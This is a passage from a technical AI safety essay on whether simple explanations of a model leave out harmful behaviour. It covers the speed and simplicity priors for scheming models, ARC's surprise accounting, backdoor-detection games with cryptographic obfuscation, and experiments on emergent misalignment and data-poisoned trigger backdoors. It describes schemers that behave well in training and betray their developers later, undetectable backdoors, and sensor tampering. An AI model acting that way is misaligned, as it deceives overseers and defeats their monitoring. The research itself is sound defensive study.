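*The Speed + Simplicity Prior* makes a similar comparison, without numbers, between storing a fact and working it out again each time. Its author expects storing to carry the smaller total penalty for length and running time, because a search has to consider several candidates before it finds the right one, but calls this intuition vague. The post also considers an honest program with an added test for whether it is still in training. Suppose this program, C, is 1,250 bits long and takes 1.01 million steps. It is longer and slower than A, so it loses at every λ. Deception can win only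 when, as in B, the scheming replaces something that an honest program would have to store.

Not every measure with "speed" in its name charges for time in this way. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior, and *The New AI* describes it as resting on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. Everything that takes longer than t steps to compute gets, in total, a probability at most proportional to 1/t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse this prior and a variant of their own. The variant uses a cost that goes back to the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

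cost = |p| + log₂(running time)

On this measure A scores about 1,219.9 bits and B about 920.5. B runs 1.5 times as long as A, which adds only 0.6 bits to its score. It would have to run more than 2^300 times as long as A to score higher. Schmidhuber's version of the measure favours B even more. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it gives each program the weight 2^(−2|p|) divided by its running time, so length counts double.

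They also prove that in their variant, the fastest programs come to dominate as the data grow, but only over rivals whose running time grows faster than theirs. If B always takes 1.5 times as long as A, its disadvantage never grows. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses the hope that a sharp speed prior would "squeeze out" the extra thinking that deception requires. For programs like A and B, the prior would need a large enough penalty that rises in proportion to the number of steps.

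### Whether a schemer is the simpler model

Evan Hubinger argues in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that real schemers would resemble Program B. He compares models that all behave perfectly in training, even after developers have searched for inputs that expose their mistakes. He divides each model into knowledge about the world, a method for achieving goals, and a goal. The first two must be much the same in every model, so the difference in length comes from the goal.

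A model that values exactly what its developers want has to contain a specification of what they want, which may be long. A model that defers to its developers has to specify correctly whom or what to defer to. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including the simplest one available. As the developers' objective gets more complicated, the honest models' descriptions get longer but the schemer's does not. An audience member objected that a schemer also needs to know what the developers want. Hubinger replied that it can work this out while running, from knowledge that every capable model has anyway, so it needs more computation but not a longer description.

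Hubinger accepts that schemers do worse on speed, but he doubts that developers could favour speed enough to matter. His main evidence is double descent, a pattern in how networks perform as they get larger. Among language models trained to translate, the smallest ones that fitted the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data. He concludes that selecting for speed makes models generalise badly. This evidence is ambiguous because he uses a model's size as a proxy for its speed, and parameter count is also one measure of description length.

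Hubinger doesn't know how large the schemer's advantage is. He thinks developers could probably overcome an advantage of 10 bits, but that 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so a schemer whose goal leaves out honesty saves at most a millionth of the network. But a schemer has to understand honesty to imitate it, so it can save parameters only in specifying which of its existing concepts to adopt as a goal. The best version of the simplicity argument is therefore that some concepts are easier to adopt than others. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one. At one parameter per bit,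 that caps the typical saving at about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

Scheming also takes time. Carlsmith imagines a network that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence and uses ten of them to decide to play along with training. Those ten steps are 0.1% of its computation, while scheming saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters, even on the more generous estimate. Carlsmith's best guess is that the loss of speed outweighs the gain in simplicity, but that both could be too small to affect the outcome of training. Scheming might also need extra parameters, in which case B might not be shorter than A.

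The simplicity argument also implies, oddly, that if training searched for the simplest long-term goal, it might produce a model that wants to maximise hydrogen, even if training had been all about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, but the full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), still puts the chance of scheming at about 25%, given ordinary training methods and goal-directed models capable of scheming. Carlsmith relies less on simplicity than on the loose thought that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well.

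### Whether counting schemers is evidence

That thought is a counting argument. As *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes them, such arguments hold that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Belrose and Pope (2024) object, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general.

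Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. It succeeds on new problems, although a counting argument predicts that it will fail, because almost every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. Ordinary training avoids such bad solutions even though networks can learn them. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data but did no better than chance on new data, and these often had weights close to those of networks that generalised well.

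Belrose and Pope also reject the simplicity argument. If "simple" means short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short names, then calling schemers simple only restates that they are likely. If it means whatever real training favours, they think the evidence is against scheming. They also doubt Hubinger's division of a model into parts, because a method that could serve any goal is hard to learn, and training tends to produce mechanisms specialised for their task. They put the chance that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

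The addition example is a strong objection to counting *functions* but a much weaker one to counting *programs*, as a reply in the comments explains. Suppose every program occupies 2,000 bits and ignores any it doesn't need. Program A needs 1,200, so the other 800 can take any value and 2^800 strings contain A. Program B needs 900, so 2^1,100 strings contain B. That is 2^300 times as many, the same advantage that Solomonoff's weighting gives B. Counted this way, programs that add should also outnumber programs that store the answers. Specifying one of 19,999 possible sums takes about 14.3 bits, so storing 992 answers takes roughly 14,000 bits, while a program that adds is far shorter.

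Belrose and Pope's parody of the simplicity argument fails for the same reason. In their version, a network that gives the same answer to every problem outside its training set is simpler than one that adds. But the first network has to either store the training answers or contain both an adder and a way to recognise the training problems.

The number of possible goals is poor evidence by itself, and the case for expecting schemers depends on whether they have shorter descriptions by whatever measure affects the outcome of training. Carlsmith's estimates suggest that any advantage is small. Real networks also have a fixed number of weights and a fixed number of steps per pass, so none of these measures describes training exactly. Experiments on what networks tend to learn are better evidence than further argument about idealised programs.

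This disagreement matters a good deal for the conjecture. If Belrose and Pope are right, developers will rarely have a schemer to explain, but if Hubinger is right, they will often have one like B, which is short because it schemes.

### Surprise accounting

An explanation needs a different measure, because the shortest explanation of anything is to say nothing. Surprise accounting, the Alignment Research Center's proposal, therefore adds a charge for whatever remains unexplained:

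total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts how often the explanation just happened to fit, or equivalently how many free choices it contains. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if the explanation were all one knew. Both are in bits, and a lower total means a better explanation. The post applies this to the eight-input circuit that always outputs TRUE because its bottom half is the negation of its top half:

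| What the explanation mentions | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pairing of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the final gate is an OR and not an AND takes one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates removes barely more bits of surprise than it uses, but the last step builds on it and removes all the remaining surprise.

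The same criterion determines whether a lookup table counts as an explanation. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a table of them may have the lowest total of any available explanation, and then it is good enough. If the network has learned a general rule, an explanation that uses the rule should have a lower total than the table.

### When a harmful branch pays for itself

A detail belongs in the best explanation only if it removes more surprise than it adds. Suppose a model has a harmful branch that runs only when 20 particular input bits are all 1, and a chain of 19 AND gates performs the check. The branch never ran on 1,000 training inputs, and the model would have failed visibly if it had. Describing what the branch does takes 200 bits. Counting as in the circuit example, with one bit for each gate that someone notices is an AND, gives:

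| What the explanation mentions | Its own surprise | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The last gate of the check | 1 | 415.0 | 416.0 |
| The last nine gates | 9 | 1.4 | 10.4 |
| All 19 gates | 19 | 0.001 | 19.0 |
| All 19 gates and the harmful branch | 219 | 0.001 | 219.0 |

The best explanation leaves out the branch, because describing it would take 200 bits and explain nothing that happened in training. The explanation also leaves out more than half of the check. Nine AND gates are enough to put the chance of triggering the branch at 1 in 1,024 per input. The true figure for random inputs is about one in a million, but with only 1,000 inputs to explain, the extra precision doesn't justify ten more bits. The conjecture holds for a model like this. The explanation doesn't describe what the model does on an input that triggers the branch.

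The answer changes if the branch sometimes runs in training without causing a visible failure. If each unexplained run adds 10 bits of surprise, including a 200-bit description of the branch reduces the total number of bits once the branch has run more than 20 times.

The answer may also change when the check is a schemer's deliberation. Suppose a schemer considers whether to lie on each of the 1,000 inputs and always decides to be honest. Christiano's argument replaces this deliberation with the fixed answer "be honest". If surprise accounting treats the 1,000 honest choices as unexplained coin flips, the fixed answer leaves 1,000 bits of surprise. A 300-bit account of the schemer's goal and reasoning that shows why it always chose honesty would be much better, and more training data would increase its advantage.

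Surprise accounting has to forbid bare assertions about the output. Otherwise "the circuit always outputs TRUE" would take only a few bits, fewer than the 23-bit explanation, without explaining anything. The post has no rule for whether an explanation may make such an assertion about a decision *inside* the model, such as "it always chooses honesty", which could be counted as a single fact that takes only a few bits. The conjecture depends on this rule. If such assertions are allowed, the simplest explanation leaves out the scheming. If they are not, it includes the scheming, and anomaly detection has to rely on sub-explanations to remove it.

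Program B is a harder case because it has no separate decision to replace. If the length of its code is a fair guide to the length of an explanation, describing its short goal and its reasoning about training takes 900 bits. Describing it as pursuing the developers' goal directly takes 1,200 bits, assuming that such a description is legitimate when that goal appears nowhere in B's code. Including the scheming therefore makes the explanation 300 bits shorter, so the omission reading fails. The detection reading could still hold if an explanation of 1,200 bits counts as small.

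The Alignment Research Center expects to have to build explanations alongside training, adjusting them step by step to reduce total surprise, so that they account for how the model was optimised, including any backdoors. The 1,000-input example suggests why studying only the finished model would not be enough. Someone explaining just its training behaviour has no reason to use 200 bits to describe a branch that never ran. Following the training lets them also ask what produced the changes that built that branch.

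## What can be proved about hidden backdoors

A harmful branch that never runs in training is a backdoor, and backdoors are simple enough to prove theorems about. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) model backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender and study when the defender can win. Their theorems imply a version of the conjecture for some kinds of function, but cryptographic obstacles prevent the same result for general circuits.

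### The rules of the game

Both players know a class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Each function takes a string of n bits and answers 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\*, a random input from D.
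3. The attacker sees x\* and chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can look at its answers on further random inputs, and must accept or reject.

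The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f\*, and also wins if the coin picks f\* but the attacker had no permitted f\* to offer. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1−δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1−δ against every attacker.

In the analogy to deception, D is the training distribution, f is a cooperative model, f\* is a deceptive one, and x\* is an input on which f\* betrays its developers. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why the defender judges one input at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no feasible examination of the model alone would reveal. A defender who also has the suspect input is better placed to detect the backdoor, and anyone using mechanistic anomaly detection has that input.

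Defence is possible because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose x\* would take two functions that disagree on very few inputs, and the defender could not tell which was the original. The attacker must also choose f before seeing x\*. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who saw x\* first could choose the function that answers 1 on x\*, then replace it with one that answers 1 somewhere else. This removes an unusual answer on x\* instead of adding one, and the defender sees the same thing in both cases.

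### With unlimited computing time

The answer depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, a threshold function on a line answers 1 if a number is at least t and 0 otherwise. Such functions can give a single number either answer, but they can never answer 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. For a neural network, the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters.

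Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best confidence a defender can achieve is, up to a constant factor in the second term:

1 − d × ε, but never less than ½

So defence is reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Otherwise the attacker can use d equally likely inputs to which the class can give any combination of answers. The attacker chooses the answers at random, then flips the one at x\*. The flipped version looks just as random as the original and differs from it on only 1/d of the inputs.

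When ε is small enough, the defender can win by learning and voting:

1. Take about 1/(5ε) random inputs, with the answers that the received function gives on them.
2. From these alone, predict the answer on the suspect input.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer.

Each sample is small enough that it has at least a four in five chance of missing every input on which f and f\* disagree. When it misses them all, the learner gets only examples of the original behaviour. The trigger is a random input, so predicting the original answer there is no harder than anywhere else.

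### Threshold functions

Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, all equally likely, and let f be the threshold at 500,000. If ε is 0.001, the attacker may move the threshold by at most 1,000. That changes the answer on x\* only if x\* is one of the 2,000 numbers closest to the threshold. For the other 99.8% of triggers, no permitted move changes the answer, so the defender could accept everything and still win 99.9% of games.

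If each function may also have one exception, a single number on which it gives the opposite answer, the VC dimension rises to 3. If the trigger is 200,000, the attacker keeps the threshold and adds an exception there, so that f\* gives 1 where f gives 0. A defender who samples 200 numbers has only a 0.02% chance of including the exception. All the other answers fit a plain threshold near 500,000, which predicts 0 for the trigger. Since f\* gives 1, the defender rejects.

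The defender will occasionally get a false alarm. If the defender puts the threshold midway between the nearest sampled numbers on either side, the threshold will be off by about 2,500 on average, and an ordinary number that falls in that gap will look suspicious. This happens about 0.25% of the time with one sample, and less often with a vote.

The fitted threshold accounts for nearly everything f\* does on normal inputs, but not for its answer on the trigger. This is the detection reading of the conjecture, but with a simple function instead of an explanation. *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on anomaly detection, describes a "simple explanations don't explain bad behavior conjecture" as "pretty load bearing" for plans based on heuristic explanations. The notes list a separate approach, which is to train a simpler network, possibly unrelated to the original, in the hope that it will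 not reproduce the anomalous behaviour. In the backdoor game, this hope can be proved correct. But the fitted function explains only the answers, and would be the same whether an honest mechanism or a scheming one produced them.

### A defence that prefers short descriptions

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence in which simplicity plays an explicit part. The defender draws a random function h, favouring functions that were likely to begin with and that mostly agree with the one received, f′:

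probability of h ∝ P(h) × exp(−m × the fraction of inputs on which h and f′ disagree)

The defender rejects if h and f′ disagree on the suspect input. The number m sets how closely h has to match f′. P can be any prior, so let it be the one that halves a function's weight for every extra bit of description. If the original function takes K bits to describe, their results then imply:

chance of failure ≤ exp(2mε) × K × ln 2 / m

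The failure rate for the honest Program A, which has 1,200 bits, is at most about 0.1% when m is 1,000,000 and ε is one in ten million.

This defence does not work against Program B, the schemer that takes only 900 bits, even though the length of the backdoored function does not appear in the bound. The bound assumes a random trigger, so the attacker needs a different backdoored function for each of many possible triggers, and these cannot all have a high probability of being drawn. Program B is a single function whose own reasoning determines when it will betray its developers. A defender who receives B is at least 2^300 times as likely to draw B as A, and a drawn copy of B agrees with the received one about the betrayal.

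ARC has the same worry about any method that replaces a suspicious model with a more "normal" one. Such methods may favour deceptive models if goal-directed reasoning is deeper and more general than the alternatives. Learning a new model from scratch could also reproduce the deception, because learning produced it originally. ARC concludes that the learning defence probably relies on the flaw in the analogy.

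The condition on ε is less of a problem. ARC argues that if a deceptive model disagreed with a cooperative one on more than about 1/d of inputs, ordinary training would expose the disagreements and remove them. This assumes that there are roughly as many training examples as parameters, and that the disagreements lower the model's training score. Invisible subversion would not lower it.

### With realistic computing time

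The prediction method behind the main theorem can take exponential time. A practical defender needs a polynomial-time method, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Christiano and colleagues show that such a defence exists whenever the class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm can usually find a close approximation to any function in the class from random examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. The defender uses this algorithm to make the predictions, and votes as before. Again ε must be small, this time below a limit that shrinks polynomially as the input length and the required confidence grow.

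A class of functions can be defended against backdoors even if it can't be learned efficiently, at least when programs can consult a shared table of random answers. One example is a class of 2^n random functions. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't replace one with another that behaves almost identically. If each function may also have one exception, the attacker can always insert a backdoor, but the function's description lists the exception, so the defender can check whether the suspect input is the one listed.

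Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches on it until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to check how deep the suspect input's leaf is.

Consider trees with at most 1,000 leaves that never look at the same bit twice on one path, and let ε be one in a trillion. If f and f\* disagree on x\*, they also disagree on every input that follows the same path as x\* through each tree. If those paths have k and k\* steps, such inputs make up at least 1/2^(k+k\*) of all inputs. For this share to stay below ε, k + k\* must be at least 40. A random input takes 20 or more steps through f less than 0.1% of the time, because f has at most 1,000 leaves and at most one input in 2^20 reaches each leaf that deep. So the trigger's path through f almost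 always has at most 19 steps, and its path through f\* must then have at least 21. A defender who rejects any input whose path has 20 or more steps therefore makes each kind of mistake less than 0.1% of the time.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function arrives at its answer and does not run it on any other input. It also fits Mark Xu's proposal for sub-explanations. An account of the tree that ignores its deepest leaves explains almost all of its behaviour on average, but not what it does on the trigger.

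A similar check can fail on other classes. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula that disagrees with a much simpler one on a single input, even though every gate in it receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A search for a gate in an unusual state would therefore find none. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active, so a defence might have to simplify the formula before inspecting it. Nobody has found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues suggest one candidate, the class of circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

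### Obfuscation

If two standard cryptographic assumptions hold, the defender loses for Boolean circuits of any polynomial size. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means that an efficient program can scramble circuits so thoroughly that, when two circuits have the same behaviour, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their scrambled versions apart. According to the Alignment Research Center, most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible.

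Under these assumptions, the attacker can choose f and f\* so that they differ only on the trigger, one input out of 2^n, and no polynomial-time defender will do noticeably better than guessing. The defender can't learn the right answer on the trigger from f's answers on other inputs, because f's answers look random to anyone without a secret key. Reading the circuit doesn't help either, because the obfuscation hides that it treats one input differently.

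The theorem does not refute the whole conjecture. A simple account that omits the harm does exist, because the n-bit key is a short account of everything f\* does except on the trigger. A defender who had the key could calculate the right answer and compare it with the model's output. But the theorem shows that, in the worst case, developers cannot find and use such an account by studying the finished model, which for a monitoring plan is nearly as bad as having no such account.

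What can be proved also depends on how the attacker installs the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training data. If training can teach a model the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training procedure. These attackers therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

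Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The argument doesn't apply to Christiano and colleagues' attacker, who chooses the function directly. A model that becomes a schemer in training has no such attacker choosing its function, which is encouraging. But Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and developers would have none before the first betrayal.

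Another option is to remove a backdoor without finding it, as in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). This is easy for very regular functions. Suppose f(x) is 1 when an odd number of the bits of x in some hidden set of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise, and the defender has a corrupted copy of f that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs. To find f(x) without trusting the copy on x, the defender picks a random string r and runs the copy on two inputs: r, and x with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. The two answers differ exactly when f(x) is 1, unless the copy is wrong on one of the inputs. Each input is random on its own, so the result is right at least 99.8% of the time, even if x is a trigger. Methods like this require a function with a known structure and inputs with a convenient distribution, and large language models meet neither condition.

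### Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

An obfuscated backdoor is hard to find, but an efficient test for it exists. It would be worse if two mechanisms could produce the same output and no efficient test could show which one did. In the easy case, a circuit outputs 1 if either A(x) or B(x) is 1, and computing A and B separately shows which was responsible. That test still works on an obfuscated circuit for anyone who knows A and B, but it may be infeasible to recover them from the obfuscated circuit.

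In other cases the circuit has no separate parts to inspect. The determinant of a grid of numbers is a sum of products, each taking one entry from every row and column. It can be zero because every product contains a zero, or because nonzero products cancel. For example, the grid with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has determinant 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0 because its products cancel. The calculation does not show which reason applies, but one can find out by replacing the nonzero entries with random numbers and recalculating. The determinant will stay zero if every product contains a zero, and will almost certainly become nonzero if the products had cancelled.

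The Fermat test for primes is a harder case, because it passes both primes and the rare Carmichael numbers, such as 561. Rabin–Miller, a stronger test, also checks the intermediate steps. Dividing 2^560 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime. The test then halves the exponent. 2^280 also leaves 1, but 2^140 leaves 67, so 67^2 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. For a prime n, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1, so 561 is not prime.

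ARC lacks an automatic way to get from the Fermat test to a stronger one. In ARC's post on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano hopes for a way to describe the stronger test as a small edit to the weaker one, such as an instruction to "randomize these parts" of the calculation. If the edit always took fewer parameters than the original test, finding it might be no harder than finding the original was. He considers this plausible for AKS, another strong test, which replaces a number in the Fermat test with an algebraic expression. Even then, one of the two learning problems might be much easier for gradient descent than the other.

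It is also unclear what should count as two different mechanisms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* presents evidence that a language model can have several structurally different circuits for a single task, each sparse and each a faithful account of the behaviour. A monitor therefore cannot treat every difference in structure as a difference in mechanism. This result is not the counterexample Christiano was looking for, which would need different mechanisms on different inputs.

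If some mechanisms are indistinguishable, neither perfect labels nor interpretability would provide a test. ARC's post considers two things developers could do instead. They could protect the sensors so well that tampering is harder than doing the task. Or they could protect them just well enough that tampering doesn't happen by accident, then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the part of the system that proposes actions, even if the part that predicts the results cannot distinguish tampering from doing the task. Christiano finds the first option frightening because the most capable systems would in effect still tamper if they could, and only the balance of physical power would prevent it.

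### Watching the training process

The game models only part of what a monitor would face. In the interview with Filan, Xu distinguishes anomalies on inputs like those in training from anomalies on new kinds of input. In the first case, a monitor can use Xu's cruder proposal of flagging every mechanism not seen in training, because after a million clean samples, false alarms should occur only about once in a million inputs. The game covers this easier case, since its trigger comes from D. If a schemer waits for signs of deployment, the monitor faces the harder case, where harmless anomalies are also common.

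Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they can watch the model being trained. The attacker in the theorem uses a secret key, and anyone who saw the key could easily detect the trigger. This is a further reason for the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan to build explanations alongside training, so that whatever the model learns is also available to the procedure that estimates its behaviour. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction, but much more likely to produce models that are obfuscated in a looser sense.

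No theorem yet shows that this works. ARC has proposed versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, or in which the original function has to be learned from a dataset. The comparison with a key may also be too optimistic. In the cryptographic construction, the key is a single string that the attacker has to use, whereas gradient descent makes many small adjustments, and the equivalent of the key might be spread across all of them.

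## What experiments show about simple solutions and harmful behaviour

No experiment has tested the conjecture itself, because nobody can yet produce the explanations it is about. Researchers have studied the related questions of whether training settles on simple solutions that include harmful behaviour, what simplified copies of a network preserve, and whether unusual activity inside a network reveals bad behaviour.

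In some of these experiments, researchers rewarded a harmful behaviour in training and later looked for the same behaviour. In others, the model did something harmful that no training example had shown. The harm in the second kind of experiment is closer to a schemer's betrayal, but the first kind is easier to set up and more common in the literature.

### Bad advice on one subject

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) an AI assistant on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The assistant then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This behaviour, called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a longer list of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

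Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports has similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that even teaching a model to stop refusing requests in one domain can cause broader harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but reports that the measured rate changes substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

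The training rewarded bad advice on one subject, such as medicine, and included no other subjects. A model could fit the examples in at least two ways. The narrow solution is to give bad advice if the question is about medicine, and the general solution is to give bad advice whatever the subject. Every question in the fine-tuning data is about medicine, so the condition in the narrow solution is always true. The argument for the conjecture relies on replacing steps like this with a constant. Replacing a schemer's decision to behave leaves a harmless model, but replacing the check for medicine leaves a model that gives bad advice about everything.

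Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions. They could train a model to learn the narrow one only by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one for the same size of change to the model's parameters, and it was more robust to small disturbances of those parameters. By these measures, the harmful solution that goes beyond the training data is the simpler one.

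*The Illusion of Expertise* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, gives a plausible mathematical reason for this. If the correct outputs in a narrow dataset have something in common, shifting the network's internal state in that direction by the same amount for every input lowers the loss on every example at once, so training keeps enlarging the shift. For the shift to depend on the subject, the network would also have to recognise the subject. The derivation is meant as motivation, not as a proof about chatbots, but it fits what Soligo and colleagues found.

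### Whether ordinary training can find the narrow solution

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage. Some schedules repeatedly raise the step size, which might push the model out of one solution and into another. None of the 29 schedules produced a model that fitted the bad advice as well as the others but was clearly better behaved elsewhere. Across most of the models and datasets they tried, broad harm increased as the training loss fell. But the schedule test covered only one model and one subject, and all the runs may have ended up at much the same solution.

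Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, ran a broader test on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on unsafe medical or sports advice and measured how often they gave unsafe answers about other subjects, such as cooking and home repairs. The more often a model gave unsafe answers about its training subject, the more often it gave them about another subject. For each pair of subjects, this relationship followed almost the same curve in all five models. After both rates were rescaled, the curve was close to a straight line, and its slope measures how readily the harm spreads.

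Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, hardly changed this slope. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slope varied by at most 0.13 across the settings tested. Small weights are one notion of simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that, for a type of network that applies the same layers repeatedly, minimising the size of the weights is equivalent to minimising description length. Stronger weight decay did not keep the harm within its subject. If a preference for small weights were the main cause of the spread, we would expect stronger weight decay to make the harm spread much further, but it did not.

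The choice of which layers to train mattered more. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slope was lower by a median of 0.28 than when they updated the whole network. Developers may therefore be able to favour narrower solutions without knowing how to describe them. The method did not work for excessive flattery, which spread to other subjects just as easily whichever layers they trained.

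These results are evidence against a general hope that simple solutions are harmless outside their training data. They are weaker evidence against the conjecture, which is about models that behave well in training. A developer who used bad medical advice as the reference for normal behaviour would already have made a serious mistake. The detection reading also requires only one small explanation that leaves out the harm, and Soligo and colleagues' narrow solution suggests that such an explanation may not have to be much longer. But that solution is a different model, so it does not show that an explanation of the broadly harmful model could leave out the broad harm.

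### When one mechanism produces both behaviours

Nadaf's experiments address this last point for one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first experiment used the model before any harmful training. The model wrote an answer and then processed the same text twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as careful. The text was identical, so any difference in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, including code and sports. The patterns that distinguished the reckless speaker from the careful one overlapped across domains 657 times as much as random patterns would.

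Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while continually erasing this shared pattern from its activations. The rate of broadly misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% without the erasure. Erasing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared pattern to a model that had not been trained on harmful data raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

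Erasing the pattern also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour that the training rewarded. This counts against the removal reading, because it suggests that largely the same mechanism produced both the training behaviour and the wider harm. An engineer who kept whatever was needed to explain the training behaviour would have kept the wider harm too. The case resembles the AI guard that protects a diamond and later steals it for the same reason, except that here the behaviour in training was already bad. The two might still be separable, since a model with the pattern erased might have learned the narrow behaviour some other way with more training.

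Removing the harm from a model that was already misaligned was harder still. Nadaf tried three ways of editing such a model's weights, and none removed its misaligned disposition. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the pattern formed again in the part of the network that Nadaf had cleared.

Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets may also rely on similar parts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their connection to misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked locations are the same in every fine-tuned model, but heads in the same location may still do different jobs. Researchers have not yet settled why narrow training has such broad effects.

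### Harm inferred from harmless examples

A model can also learn harmful behaviour from examples that contain none. In a study of "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. One answer, for example, gave Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for answers in an unusual format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples.

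*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset. The unusual format was a backdoor trigger that the models had seen in training. When a question asked for that format, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. They behaved normally without it. Betley and colleagues also studied "inductive backdoors", in which a model infers both the trigger and the behaviour.

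The Hitler experiment is a better test than the bad medical advice experiment of whether simple explanations leave out harmful behaviour, because its training data contained no harmful answers. A list of 90 preferences would explain the training answers, but "answer as Hitler would" is a much shorter explanation for a model that already knows his biography. That explanation also predicts harmful answers that were not in the training data. The simplest explanation of harmless behaviour can therefore include harmful behaviour, at least when someone has designed the data to have this effect.

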